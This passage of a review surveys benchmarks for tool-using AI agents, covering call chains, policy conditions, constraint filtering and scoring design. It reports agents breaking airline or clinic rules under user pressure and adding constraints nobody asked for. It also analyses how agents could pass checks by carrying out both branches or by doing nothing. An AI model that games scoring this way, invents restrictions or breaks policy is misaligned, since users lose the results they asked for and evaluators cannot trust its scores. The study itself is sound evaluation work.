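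FuncBenchGen's functions have no natural meaning, which makes it hard to apply the scores to real tools. A model can guess from the names that `search_hotels` comes before `book_hotel`, but a name like `func_yep` gives no such clue. In other respects the tasks are easier than real ones, because each function returns a single number, while a real hotel search might return dozens of fields. The tasks also contain no conditions or loops, such as repeating a search until it finds a free room. Maekawa and colleagues leave these for future work.

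### NESTFUL and ToolHop

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) builds chains from functions with a clear meaning. Of its 1,861 tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems, which average 5.1 calls. The others use general Python functions and average 2.1 calls. One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The reference calls compute the poster's area, divide it by 2, divide the result by π and take the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet.

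In the main test, the model writes the whole chain before any function runs. It labels each call and uses that label wherever a later call needs the result, so the first division takes `$var_0.result$` as its input. GPT-4o reproduced the full reference sequence in 28% of tasks but got the right final answer in 60%, because a different sequence can give the same answer.

The best models found the right answer in about 75% of tasks with a single dependency, but did much worse with two or more. They also had trouble when one call needed the results of two others, such as subtracting the square of 3 from the square of 4. The notation may have caused some of these failures, since the open models had probably never seen the labels in training. Basu and colleagues found that models often assigned labels wrongly or passed on the wrong one.

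*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces ParamBench, a benchmark for parameter values, reports newer NESTFUL results. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.4% without examples and 42.0% with three. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 60%, because the protocol scores single calls. The model receives the name of the tool and the outputs of the earlier calls, and only has to fill in the parameters of the next one, so errors can't compound.

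Strict scoring may partly explain why such a strong model fails most of these calls. The parameters must match the reference exactly, so a model that divided the poster's area by π first and then by 2 would fail, even though the radius would be the same. Without examples, it may also be unclear whether to write an earlier result as a number or as a label. Yu and colleagues don't report how many failures have these causes.

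*ToolHop* uses factual questions instead of calculations. Ye, Du and colleagues (2025) started with 995 multi-step questions and had GPT-4o help create a tool for each step, 3,912 in total. Each question needs three to seven tools. In one, the agent has to work out on which day of the week the English inventor who developed the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. It must first find the inventor, Herbert Akroyd Stuart, then his date of birth, 28 January 1864, and then the weekday, Thursday.

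GPT-4o scored highest of the 14 models, with 49.04% when it had to use the tools and 23.12% when it had none. It could therefore answer almost a quarter of the questions without any tool calls. FuncBenchGen's random values would prevent this.

Some models failed because they didn't wait for results. Qwen2.5-32B made several calls at once on 75% of the questions and invented values it should have taken from the results of earlier calls. It scored 25.03%. The 72B version did this on only 4% of the questions and scored 45.43%, though its size probably helped too.

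ToolHop also shows that agents can recover from errors. On questions where GPT-4o made an invalid call, it still reached the right answer 47.87% of the time when the error message was detailed, compared with 24.47% when the message indicated only that the call had failed.

### Reasoning or bookkeeping?

The previous section defined taking a value from an earlier result as copying if only one value fits. Each transfer in FuncBenchGen is therefore copying, because every function returns one number and the number's subtype shows where it belongs. The reasoning consists of working out which functions the task needs and in what order to call them.

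When an agent uses a value it hasn't obtained, the error data don't clearly show whether it misunderstood the order of the calls or lost track of what it already had. The repair, a list of known values, doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because it makes those values easier to find and also helps the agent plan its next call by showing which values are missing.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating errors in choosing a tool from errors in copying a value. In its tasks, each call returns a number, and the agent passes it unchanged to one of two tools, depending on whether the number is odd or even. When the earlier calls in the conversation were all correct, five open models made 389 errors in total, all of them wrong choices of tool rather than miscopied numbers. When the prompt announced the order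 of the tools, two Llama models made no errors. The copying was easy, however, because the number had appeared only one turn earlier.

The same experiment shows how scoring can exaggerate the damage from an early mistake. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of the calls right when its history was correct but only 18% when it had to continue from its own earlier calls. After a wrong choice, the agent had a different number and could not produce the reference values, so the scoring program marked all later calls as wrong. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls, accepting any that continued correctly from the number the agent had. By this measure, an earlier mistake reduced accuracy by only 15% for Llama and 32% for the other model with enough data.

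Models can make bookkeeping errors even when they don't have to plan. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the prompt contained both the plan and the dictionary, yet the accuracy of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up more than 2,100 dictionary values in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, but it solved only 15% of FuncBenchGen's tasks with 20 functions. This suggests that GPT-5 found working out the order of calls harder than bookkeeping, although the two tasks differ in other ways, such as the number of turns. Running FuncBenchGen with the correct order of calls in the prompt would test this more directly, because any remaining failures would be bookkeeping errors.

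## Tasks whose next call depends on a condition

The taxi booking in the Lisbon task involves a conditional branch, a point where the correct next call depends on whether some fact, found during the task, holds. If φ is the condition and *s* is the state of the environment, then

next(*s*) = *a* if φ(*s*) is true, and *b* if it is false

where *b* can be a different call, a reply to the user or no call at all.

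The condition can be in the user's request, in a written policy or in the state of the system. A user who writes "if it rains, move the booking" states the condition directly. A policy may contain dozens of rules, and the agent has to notice which one applies. The agent may learn that a phone has no signal only when a message fails to send.

### Conditions in the request

Few benchmarks seem to focus on explicit if-then requests, though some terms in the literature can suggest otherwise. *C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores agents with a "decision tree" that lists the valid orders of a fixed set of calls. In the paper's example, an agent uses four tools to make a presentation about popular films. The tree has five paths because the agent can make some calls earlier, later or at the same time, but every path contains the same four calls.

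*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service benchmark from the company Sierra, contains some real conditions. A language model, called the user simulator, plays the customer and follows a script that the agent can't see. In one script, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size one with clicky switches and RGB lighting, but will take one without a backlight if that isn't available.

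Another customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the agent must compare the savings. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the correct call is to return the bottle.

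Yao and colleagues give no separate score for tasks with such preferences, and a failure on one of these tasks may have a cause other than the preference. In the keyboard task, for example, GPT-4o exchanged only one of the two items the customer wanted to exchange, although the policy allows just one exchange call per order.

### Conditions in a written policy

The conditions in τ-bench come mainly from policies. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the agent's instructions include the policy for the relevant domain. At the end of each task, a program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information.

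The airline's cancellation rule shows how a policy determines a call. The agent may cancel a trip only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- The airline cancelled the flight.
- The ticket is in business class.
- The customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons.

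Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my trip to Seattle. My plans have changed." The policy sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The agent looks up the reservation and finds an insured economy ticket from 10 May for a trip that hasn't started. The airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The insurance doesn't cover a change of plans, so the agent has to refuse. Changing one or two facts can change the correct action:

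| Change to the case | Correct action |
|---|---|
| None | Refuse |
| The customer is ill | Cancel |
| The customer booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May | Cancel |
| The ticket is in business class | Cancel |
| The customer is a gold member | Refuse |
| The customer is ill but has already flown one leg | Transfer to a human |

When cancelling is correct, the agent asks for confirmation and then calls `cancel_reservation`. The tool doesn't check the rule, so it would also carry out a forbidden cancellation without an error. The agent has to combine facts from the database, such as the booking time, with the reason for cancelling, which only the customer knows.

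GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models in the original tests, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. In retail, wrong parameter values or wrong information for the customer were a bigger problem than branches, accounting for 55% of the 36 failures that Yao and colleagues examined. They attributed another 25% to wrong decisions about the rules and 19% to requests that the agent only partly fulfilled.

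Later models did better on the airline tasks, though not uniformly. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models with the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the 50 tasks, and GPT-5 completed 30%. Each task is worth two percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little.

Sierra has since extended the benchmark twice. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer can also make tool calls, and the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which includes a banking domain where the agent has to find the relevant rule in a set of 698 documents before applying it.

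### SOPBench and the order of checks

SOPBench takes its name from standard operating procedures, the step-by-step rules that organisations give their staff. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, describe its first version, with 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, a library, an online market and a motor vehicle office. The later version has seven domains and more than 900 tasks. (Amazon's *SOP-Bench* (2025) is a separate benchmark with a similar name.)

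Each task centres on one action, such as scheduling a driving test. The agent may schedule the test only if the user is at least 16, is eligible to take it and has asked for a valid time slot. Li and colleagues vary which conditions hold. In one case all three hold, in another the slot is invalid, and in a third the user isn't eligible. GPT-4o writes a request and a starting database for each case, and a program confirms the expected outcome. A rule can require one condition, at least one of several, all of several, or several in a fixed order.

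An agent has to pass three checks:

1. It never performs an action whose conditions don't hold.
2. The final database matches the one that a program produces by enforcing the rules in code.
3. The agent made the required verification calls before the action.

The third check catches agents that guess. An agent that schedules the test without looking up the user's age fails even if the user turns out to be 30. The models' most common error was skipping the required checks or making them in the wrong order, followed by wrong decisions about whether to act.

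GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Models that reasoned at length before acting did much better in healthcare, the only domain where Li and colleagues tested them. OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of those tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. The "Thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 83%, compared with 23% for the standard version, although the two versions also used different formats for tool calls.

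A user can sometimes persuade an agent to break a rule it knows. When a second model played a user who kept pressing for the action in another healthcare test, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 51% to 26%.

### Conditions in the state of the system

In ToolSandbox, the Apple benchmark, some tools work only if the phone has the right settings. Sending a message requires cellular service, and searching for stock prices requires Wi-Fi. Low battery mode prevents the agent from turning either of them on. If a user wants to send a message while cellular service is off and low battery mode is on, the agent has to make three calls in this order:

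1. Turn off low battery mode.
2. Turn on cellular service.
3. Send the message.

The user doesn't mention any of these settings. The agent can check the cellular status first, or try to send the message and read the error.

Of the 1,032 scenarios, 192 have such a state dependency. Lu and colleagues score them with milestones, events that have to occur in a trajectory, some of them in a set order. If the task is to send a message while cellular service is off, the milestones are that the agent turns on the service, looks up the contact, and calls the message tool with the right values, and that the message appears in the database. The score is the average match with the milestones, so an agent can earn partial credit.

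Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5 out of 100 on these scenarios, GPT-4o 84.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.6. Two larger models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, scored lower, at 74.5 and 69.2. They tended to make dependent calls at the same time. For example, after a search for holidays failed, GPT-4 turned on Wi-Fi and repeated the search in the same batch of calls. ToolSandbox always assumes the unfavorable order for such calls, so the search failed again. GPT-4 had apparently identified the need to turn on Wi-Fi, but not the need to wait for the result before searching again.

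Mistakes are easier to recover from in these branches than under the airline's cancellation rule, because a wrong call produces an error and the agent can try again. The agent may not even need to check the condition. If it always turned off low battery mode and turned on cellular service before sending a message, it would reach the milestones whatever the settings were, though the user might object to losing low battery mode unnecessarily.

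### Workflow graphs without branches

*OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), built at the Korean company Kakao, tests whether a model can plan a workflow and assign its parts to other models. It has separate English and Korean versions. The English one has 219 conversations, 317 planning cases and 706 tool calls. A program compares the model's plan with a reference graph by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other.

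The graphs contain no conditional branches. Each workflow has a status, a type, a list of steps and, if necessary, a list of the workflows that must finish first. An arrow therefore shows only the order of workflows, and there is no field for a condition. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight and a hotel and then shares the itinerary, regardless of how the bookings turn out. Models are instructed to start a new workflow when the next step depends on an earlier outcome, but this splits the plan at the branch without recording the condition. For the Lisbon request, the graph could show that the taxi comes after the distance check but not that it depends on the result.

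The benchmark does test conditions in a separate part, where the model has to decide whether to make a call. One user wants a dentist appointment at 4:10 p.m., but the tool accepts only appointments on the hour or half-hour, so the model should reject the call and suggest another time. It should also not make the call if the user hasn't given enough information.

### Lucky branches and twin tasks

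If the default branch, such as doing what the user asked, is correct in 70% of a benchmark's tasks, an agent that always takes it will score 70% without reading the conditions.

The solution is to pair each task with a version that reverses the condition, like the Lisbon task with the venue 8 km from the airport, and to give credit only if the agent passes both. An agent that always takes the default branch scores 0% because it fails one version of every pair. An agent that reads conditions correctly 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if its errors in the two versions are independent. If they aren't, its score is still between 80% and 90%.

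| Agent | Single tasks | Twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default branch | 70% | 0% |
| Picks a branch by coin flip | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the condition half the time, otherwise takes the default | 85% | 50% |
| Reads the condition correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 81% |

On single tasks, the agent that ignores half the conditions scores only five points lower than the one that reads 90% of them correctly, but on twin pairs the gap is 31 points.

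*OrchestrationBench* includes a model that often chose the right branch by luck. On the English data, the Korean model Kanana 1.5 decided correctly between calling and rejecting in 76.6% of cases, but it never correctly rejected a call. Its F1 score for rejections, which combines how many of its rejections were right with how many of the necessary ones it made, was therefore zero. The best model, Qwen3-235B, was only 11 points more accurate, at 87.6%, but its F1 score for rejections was 0.74.

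Kanana's reported accuracy on the Korean data is only 43.3%. For all 18 models, the Korean "accuracy" equals the average of the F1 scores for calls and rejections, which penalises a model that never rejects. The English figures don't follow this formula, so Kanana's low Korean score doesn't mean it made worse decisions in Korean. Ahn and colleagues conclude from the two sets of figures that Claude Sonnet 4 decides better in English, but much of the difference between its scores comes from the change of measure.

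Yao and colleagues tested for luck in another way, by removing the policy from the agent's instructions:

| Model and domain | With policy | Without policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, retail | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% |

In retail, GPT-4o kept 93% of its success rate without the policy. Yao and colleagues infer that its successes there came mostly from common sense, but this may overstate the role of common sense, because the retail tools contain some of the same rules. For example, the exchange tool's description includes the limit of one return or exchange per order, and the tool rejects orders that haven't arrived yet. In the airline domain, the agent has to apply the rules for cancelling and changing flights itself, and GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its success rate without the policy.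 GPT-3.5 lost little there, probably because it could barely apply the rules even when it had them.

Several benchmarks contain cases that could be made into twins, which differ only in the condition. SOPBench tests the same action with its conditions met and unmet, and many ToolSandbox scenarios repeat a request with a setting turned off. But both score each case separately, and SOPBench also changes the request and database between cases. *RealControlBench* (2026) comes closest, with 8,100 contrastive pairs covering three decisions: making a call, asking for missing information and making no call. For instance, adding a missing tool changes the correct decision from making no call to making one. Its separate set of 3,109 open-ended decisions is also well balanced, so an agent that always made a call would be right only 39% of the time. But scoring both cases in a pair together still seems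 to be rare.

### Agents that carry out both branches

Suppose a user writes, "If it rains on Thursday, book the museum, otherwise book the boat trip." An agent could book both without checking the forecast. A score that counts only required calls would give it full marks, as it would the agent that booked all three Lisbon hotels. The agent would also pass both twin tasks, so twin tasks work only if the scoring penalises unwanted actions.

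TRAJECT-Bench's Inclusion score would not detect the extra booking. ToolSandbox's milestones would not detect it either, unless the task's designers added a minefield (an event that sets the score to zero) or a check that part of the database stays unchanged. τ-bench's state check would detect it because the final database has to match the correct outcome exactly. SOPBench would detect a forbidden action even if the agent later reversed it, because a program checks the conditions each time the agent acts.

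A check of the database state can't detect an action that doesn't change the database. In τ-bench, transferring a customer to a human is such an action, so an agent that should only refuse a cancellation could also transfer the customer and still pass. Doing nothing also leaves the database unchanged, which can help an agent pass tasks where it should refuse. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which uses τ²-bench to test a method for keeping agents within a policy, also requires statements about the conversation to be true. These statements can cover what the agent told the customer as well as what it changed.

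## Filtering candidates by constraints

An agent that knows which call to make may still have to choose which of several options to use in it. The feasible set contains every option that meets all the hard constraints. In the Lisbon task, the hard constraints were the 1 km limit and breakfast, and only hotel A met both. If several options qualify, the agent also has to rank them in a separate step.

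### Local and global constraints

The 1 km limit is a local constraint, because the agent can check each hotel on its own. A global constraint applies to several choices together. Suppose a user wants a flight for under €400, four nights in a hotel for under €150 a night, and a total under €900. Two flights and two hotels pass their own limits. The table shows what each pair costs:

| | Flight X, €390 | Flight Y, €330 |
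|---|---|---|
| Hotel P, €120 a night | €870 | €810 |
| Hotel Q, €145 a night | €970 | €910 |

Only the pairs with hotel P cost less than €900. Hotel Q is a decoy, a candidate that passes the local checks but makes the whole solution fail. An agent that looked only at the nightly price could book Q and then find that no flight fits the budget. If flight Y cost €310, Q and Y together would cost €890, and Q would no longer be a decoy, so the agent can't tell from Q's record alone whether Q is acceptable.

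Let *x*ᵢ be the candidate chosen for part *i* of a task, ℓᵢ the local constraints on that part and *g* the global constraints. The feasible set is then

*F* = {(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) : ℓᵢ(*x*ᵢ) holds for every *i*, and *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) holds}

An agent can use a constraint on a single list of candidates to shorten that list without looking at the others. If a constraint depends on candidates from several lists, the agent has to check it on combinations of them, and the number of combinations is the product of those lists' lengths.

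### Limits on the agent's conduct

A developer can also restrict how the agent works, for example by allowing only five tool calls. The feasible set stays the same because this limit doesn't make any hotel unacceptable, but the set can become harder to find. If the agent needs a separate call to get each hotel's distance, it can't check all 40 hotels.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, test restrictions of this kind. Their 200 tasks draw on twelve categories of constraint:

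| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Resource | rounds of interaction; total calls; calls to particular tools |
| Behaviour | calls that must come first; calls that must occur together; number of simultaneous calls |
| Toolset | available tools and parameters; required parameters; parameter types |
| Response | length; format; required content |

The toolset group covers the same things as a schema check. The response group mostly concerns the form of the final answer. None of the categories tests whether an agent can pick a suitable hotel from a list.

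The benchmark builds on existing questions that came with an average of nine tools. A language model solved each question, then added constraints consistent with its solution. Students checked the results. The average task has constraints from seven categories. During the test, a program checks every step. If the agent breaks a constraint, the program returns an explanation and lets the agent try again.

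There are two scores. The solve rate counts tasks in which the agent answered every part of the question and corrected any violations. The perfect solve rate counts only tasks without violations. These are the percentages for five of the nine models, with reasoning turned on:

| Model | Solve rate | Perfect solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3 | 10.5 |
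| OpenAI o3 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.3 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.2 broke fewer rules than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a larger share of its violations, at 65%, while o3 corrected 19%. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks, most often a rule about resources or the response. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for finishing a task by trial and error, which would teach them to ignore limits on the number of calls.

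The low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the constraints, because the original questions were already hard and an agent that follows every constraint but gets the answer wrong fails on both scores. Running the same questions without the added constraints would show how much they lower the scores.

### AgentCE-Bench

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around local and global constraints. Each task is a grid with five rows and seven columns, such as a timetable of five days by seven periods. Most of the 35 slots are usually already filled, and the agent has to fill the rest, called hidden slots, by choosing from 25 candidates for each. The tasks cover six domains: courses, shopping, travel, staff rotas, meals and computer parts.

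Each hidden slot has local constraints, usually on two attributes, and the whole grid has global ones. The candidates for a slot are of three kinds:

- The truth is the one correct answer.
- Filter candidates fail a local constraint.
- Decoys pass the local constraints but break a global one.

The agent can query a slot's candidates by one attribute at a time, for example to find all courses that cost at most 460. It can also place a candidate in a slot or clear the slot. One tool checks whether a slot meets its local constraints, and another checks whether the whole grid meets the global ones. Both return only yes or no. The tools read from fixed files, so the benchmark needs no simulated user or website.

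Two settings control the difficulty. The number of hidden slots, *H*, determines how many choices the agent has to make, and the decoy budget, *B*, is the number of decoys across the whole task. The main test combines six values of *H*, from 1 to 21, with nine values of *B*, from 0 to 25. This gives 54 tasks per domain and 324 in total. (One combination can't exist as described, since 25 decoys and the truth don't fit in a single list of 25.)

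### A course timetable with 15 decoys

In the paper's example, the agent has to fill five slots in a course timetable. The global constraints include a minimum of 85 credits and a maximum total price of 10,895. One slot requires a course with a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. The right answer for that slot is "Analysis 191", which has a difficulty of 1 and costs 379.

The slot has 24 wrong candidates. Of these, 17 fail a local limit and 7 are decoys, so local filtering leaves eight courses. The task has 15 decoys, split 7, 5, 2, 1 and 0 over the five slots. After local filtering, each slot still has its decoys and the truth, and the number of possible timetables is

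(7 + 1) × (5 + 1) × (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 288

Without filtering, there would be 25⁵ combinations, or almost 9.8 million. Local filtering removes nearly all of them, but an agent that then picked at random would have only a 1 in 288 chance of being right.

The generator guarantees that exactly one of the 288 timetables is correct. It adds decoys slot by slot, and accepts a new decoy only if the timetable breaks a global constraint for every mix of true entries and decoys in the earlier slots, with true entries in all later ones. In any timetable that contains decoys, every slot after the last decoy holds a true entry, so the generator already checked that timetable when it added that decoy and found a violation, which leaves only the timetable without decoys.

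Where possible, the generator also chooses decoys that cause no visible problem until later slots are filled. An expensive course may fit the budget at first but push the total over it when the agent fills the last slot. Even an agent that checks the running total after each choice may therefore notice the mistake late and have to go back.

The decoy budget is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the number of combinations depends on how the generator splits the decoys among slots. Fifteen decoys in one slot give 16 combinations, while three in each of five slots give 4⁵ = 1,024.

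### Scores on AgentCE-Bench

Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models, with up to 600 steps per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved and the average number of steps it took.

| Model | Solved | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.6% | 284 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.4% | 174 |
| MiroThinker mini 30B | 10.2% | 228 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.1% | 145 |
| MiniMax M2 | 44.1% | 357 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46.0% | 134 |
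| GLM-4.7 | 46.9% | 191 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 57.1% | 454 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.6% | 436 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 69.1% | 165 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.7% | 175 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 75.0% | 156 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 84.9% | 234 |

Scores varied widely, and larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally did better. The best model solved 94% of the course tasks but 78% of the travel tasks. Each domain had 54 tasks and was run once, so the difference is nine tasks.

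To isolate the effect of decoys, Yang and colleagues fixed the number of hidden slots at 15 and raised the decoy budget from 0 to 25. Scores fell consistently for the three Qwen3.5 models they tested (4B, 9B and 27B). The length of the candidate lists also stayed the same, so the fall is good evidence that global constraints make the tasks harder for these models.

### Reasoning or trial and error?

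An agent could solve some of these tasks without reasoning about the totals. After local filtering, it could try one combination after another in the slots and call the global checker each time. If it changed one slot at a time, each attempt would take two calls. In the timetable example, it would need at most about 576 calls, and about half that on average, which is within the limit of 600 steps.

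The benchmark limits the number of global checks, but Yang and colleagues don't give the limit. Blind search would almost always fail on the example with ten checks and always succeed with 300. It is less likely to succeed on large tasks, because 25 decoys spread evenly over 15 slots leave about 1.9 million combinations.

In 14 of the 54 settings, the agent doesn't have to combine choices. Six of these have no decoys, so local filtering is enough. The other eight have one hidden slot, so the agent has at most 25 candidates to try. Together, the 14 settings make up a quarter of the score.

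The generator favours decoys that exceed an upper limit, such as the total price, which may allow another shortcut. A decoy has to break a global constraint even when every other slot is right, so one that breaks the price limit must cost more than the correct course. If all the decoys in a task break the price limit, the agent can pick the cheapest course that passes the local constraints in each slot, without adding up the total price. Other decoys break limits on credits or repeated categories, and picking the cheapest course would not always avoid them.

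The scores alone don't show whether the models used either method. The MiniMax models took far more steps than Qwen models with better scores, possibly because they tried many combinations or repeated queries. Counting the global checks in each run and testing the models without the global checker would help. Running a simple program that always picks the cheapest qualifying candidate would show how many tasks the shortcut solves.

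### Search and filtering in conversation

The agent in AgentCE-Bench receives all the constraints at the start, but real customers often add them one at a time. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conversations. The benchmark, built at the bank Capital One, has 525 scripted customer goals and 76 tools. It covers eleven services, such as hotels, flights and bars, and 14 combinations of them.

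One customer wants a hotel in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with valet parking, then asks for a spa, and then for a pool. The reference answer has three calls:

| Call | Tool | Hotels it works on | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_hotel` | all hotels in Elizabeth | valet parking |
| 2 | `filter_hotel` | results of call 1 | spa |
| 3 | `filter_hotel` | results of call 2 | pool |

Each filter call includes a cache key, which identifies a saved list of results. If the agent's third call used the key for the first list, the spa requirement would no longer apply. The tools compare the hotels with the constraints, while the agent must turn each new wish into the right parameter and keep track of which list the customer means.

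A conversation passes only if the agent makes every reference call with the right parameters and gets the same outputs. An agent that ran a new search for all three features could find the same hotels and still fail. The customer would accept those hotels, but the agent's instructions tell it to filter earlier results where possible.

Each model attempted every task three times. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, did best, passing 61% of the tasks at least once and 41% all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 34% of the tasks all three times, and GPT-5.4 passed 21%. The GPT-5.4 models ran at low reasoning effort, so their ranking may partly reflect that setting.

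Results also varied greatly between services. Several models passed all three attempts in 88% of the bar tasks, but no model did so in more than 4% of the restaurant tasks. Winata and colleagues attribute the low restaurant scores to the service's 15 tools, the most of any service. The number of tools can't be the main reason, though, because GPT-5.4 passed all three attempts in 50% of the tasks that combined restaurants with attractions and cafés, which offered 26 tools. The restaurant-only tasks may require more difficult actions, or have reference calls that are hard to reproduce.

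In one failure, GPT-5.4 nano added constraints that the customer hadn't requested. The customer wanted a cruise from Seattle to Alaska with a balcony cabin for under $6,000 per person. The agent also specified a ship tier and an empty list of trip lengths, and the search returned nothing. Suitable cruises existed, but the agent made 21 failed attempts with such invalid values until it ran out of turns.

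### TravelPlanner and its successors

*TravelPlanner* (2024) made constraint filtering a standard test for agents. Agents had to plan multi-day trips using tools for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The hard constraints came from the request and included the budget, cuisine and type of accommodation. A plan also had to meet unstated "commonsense" constraints.

GPT-4 Turbo met 63% of the individual commonsense constraints but produced a fully correct plan for only 0.6% of the tasks. No other model produced any fully correct plans. Even with all the necessary information provided in advance, the best agent did worse on the hard constraints than a greedy search, a simple program that picks the best-looking option at each step.

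Later systems scored much higher, largely because of the software around the model. In *Behavior2Trip* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached only 1.5%, and a small model trained for travel planning reached 9.0%. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the benchmark's 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-4.1. Its system separates retrieval from planning and revises the plan up to eight times. The 2024 result came from a different set of tasks, but that can hardly explain a gap of 90 points.

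*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested 15 models on 533 trips, each shown to be solvable by a reference plan that gets full marks. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the trips, and the median model did so for 6.6%. Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved needs that the travellers hadn't stated, such as facilities for children. On every other requirement, it failed at most 13.3% of the relevant tasks.

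### Requests that nothing satisfies

Sometimes no candidate meets all the constraints. T1-Bench avoids such requests, but TREK includes 267 of them, divided equally between three causes: no flight serves a required route, the budget is too low, or a named hotel, attraction or type of car doesn't exist. The agent has to refuse and give the right cause. An agent that refused every request and blamed the budget would get a third of these tasks right and none of the solvable ones. GPT-5.6 handled 97.0% of the impossible trips correctly, while Qwen3-Next 80B handled 23.2%.

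A correct refusal still leaves the user without a trip. A helpful agent might suggest dropping a constraint, but it would need to know which one matters least to the user. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests this with a database of cars. Suppose a buyer wants a recent car with low fuel consumption, but no car meets both requirements. If the buyer has mentioned a long commute and high fuel bills, the agent should accept an older car.

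Each of the roughly 120 tasks fixes four features, including the make and the transmission, and adds two or four preferences, but no single car meets all of these preferences. The benchmark assigns a hidden weight to each preference, and a language model writes a short description of a buyer whose motives reflect these weights. The agent asks this simulated buyer questions. It should then drop the lowest-weighted preference and recommend the best remaining car.

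Kurmaz compares three ways to estimate the weights:

- Local weighting: the agent asks about one feature at a time and rates its importance from that answer alone.
- Global weighting: the agent rates all the preferences together after the conversation.
- Pairwise ranking: the agent compares the preferences two at a time and drops the one with the fewest wins.

There are also two baselines that ignore importance. The greedy one drops whichever preference leaves the smallest non-empty list of cars. The other uses a program to detect the conflict and find a repair.

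The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks in which the agent dropped the intended preference, and the second is the percentage in which it also recommended the intended car.

| Method | Four preferences, only one repair works | Four preferences, any repair works | Two preferences, any repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46 / 44 | 55 / 48 | 63 / 59 |
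| Global weighting | 66 / 24 | 40 / 25 | 66 / 24 |
| Pairwise ranking | 49 / 17 | 13 / 10 | 49 / 22 |
| Greedy | 44 / 20 | 13 / 13 | 49 / 49 |
| Conflict detection | 15 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 22 / 17 |

The tasks where dropping any one preference would work are the best test of whether the agent understands the buyer, because the agent can't tell from the database which one to drop. With four preferences, a random choice would be right 25% of the time. Local weighting was right in 55% of these tasks and the greedy method in 13%.

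When only one repair works, an agent that knows all the preferences can find it without understanding the buyer, by dropping each preference in turn and checking whether any cars appear. The greedy method does essentially this, but it was right in only 44% of those tasks. In 37% of them, it found cars without dropping anything. No car met all the preferences, so it must have missed or misread at least one during the conversation.

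Local weighting left the agent with no car to recommend in 34% of the tasks with a single repair. Using the greedy method as a fallback solved this problem but hardly changed how often the agent dropped the right preference.

Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on 80% of the tasks and tested it on the rest. The share of correct cars rose from 36% to 48% with local weighting, and the share of correctly dropped preferences rose from 40% to 56% with global weighting. All four rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests a test set of 25 tasks and gains of three and four tasks. The other models in the study have only eight or nine billion parameters, and much larger models may be better at inferring what a buyer would give up.

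## Choosing the best of the candidates that qualify

When several candidates meet every hard constraint, the agent has to rank them by an objective, which is a quantity, such as price, that the user wants as low or as high as possible. The agent can confirm that a hotel is acceptable by reading only that hotel's record, but confirming that it is the cheapest acceptable hotel also requires checking that every other hotel is either unacceptable or no cheaper.

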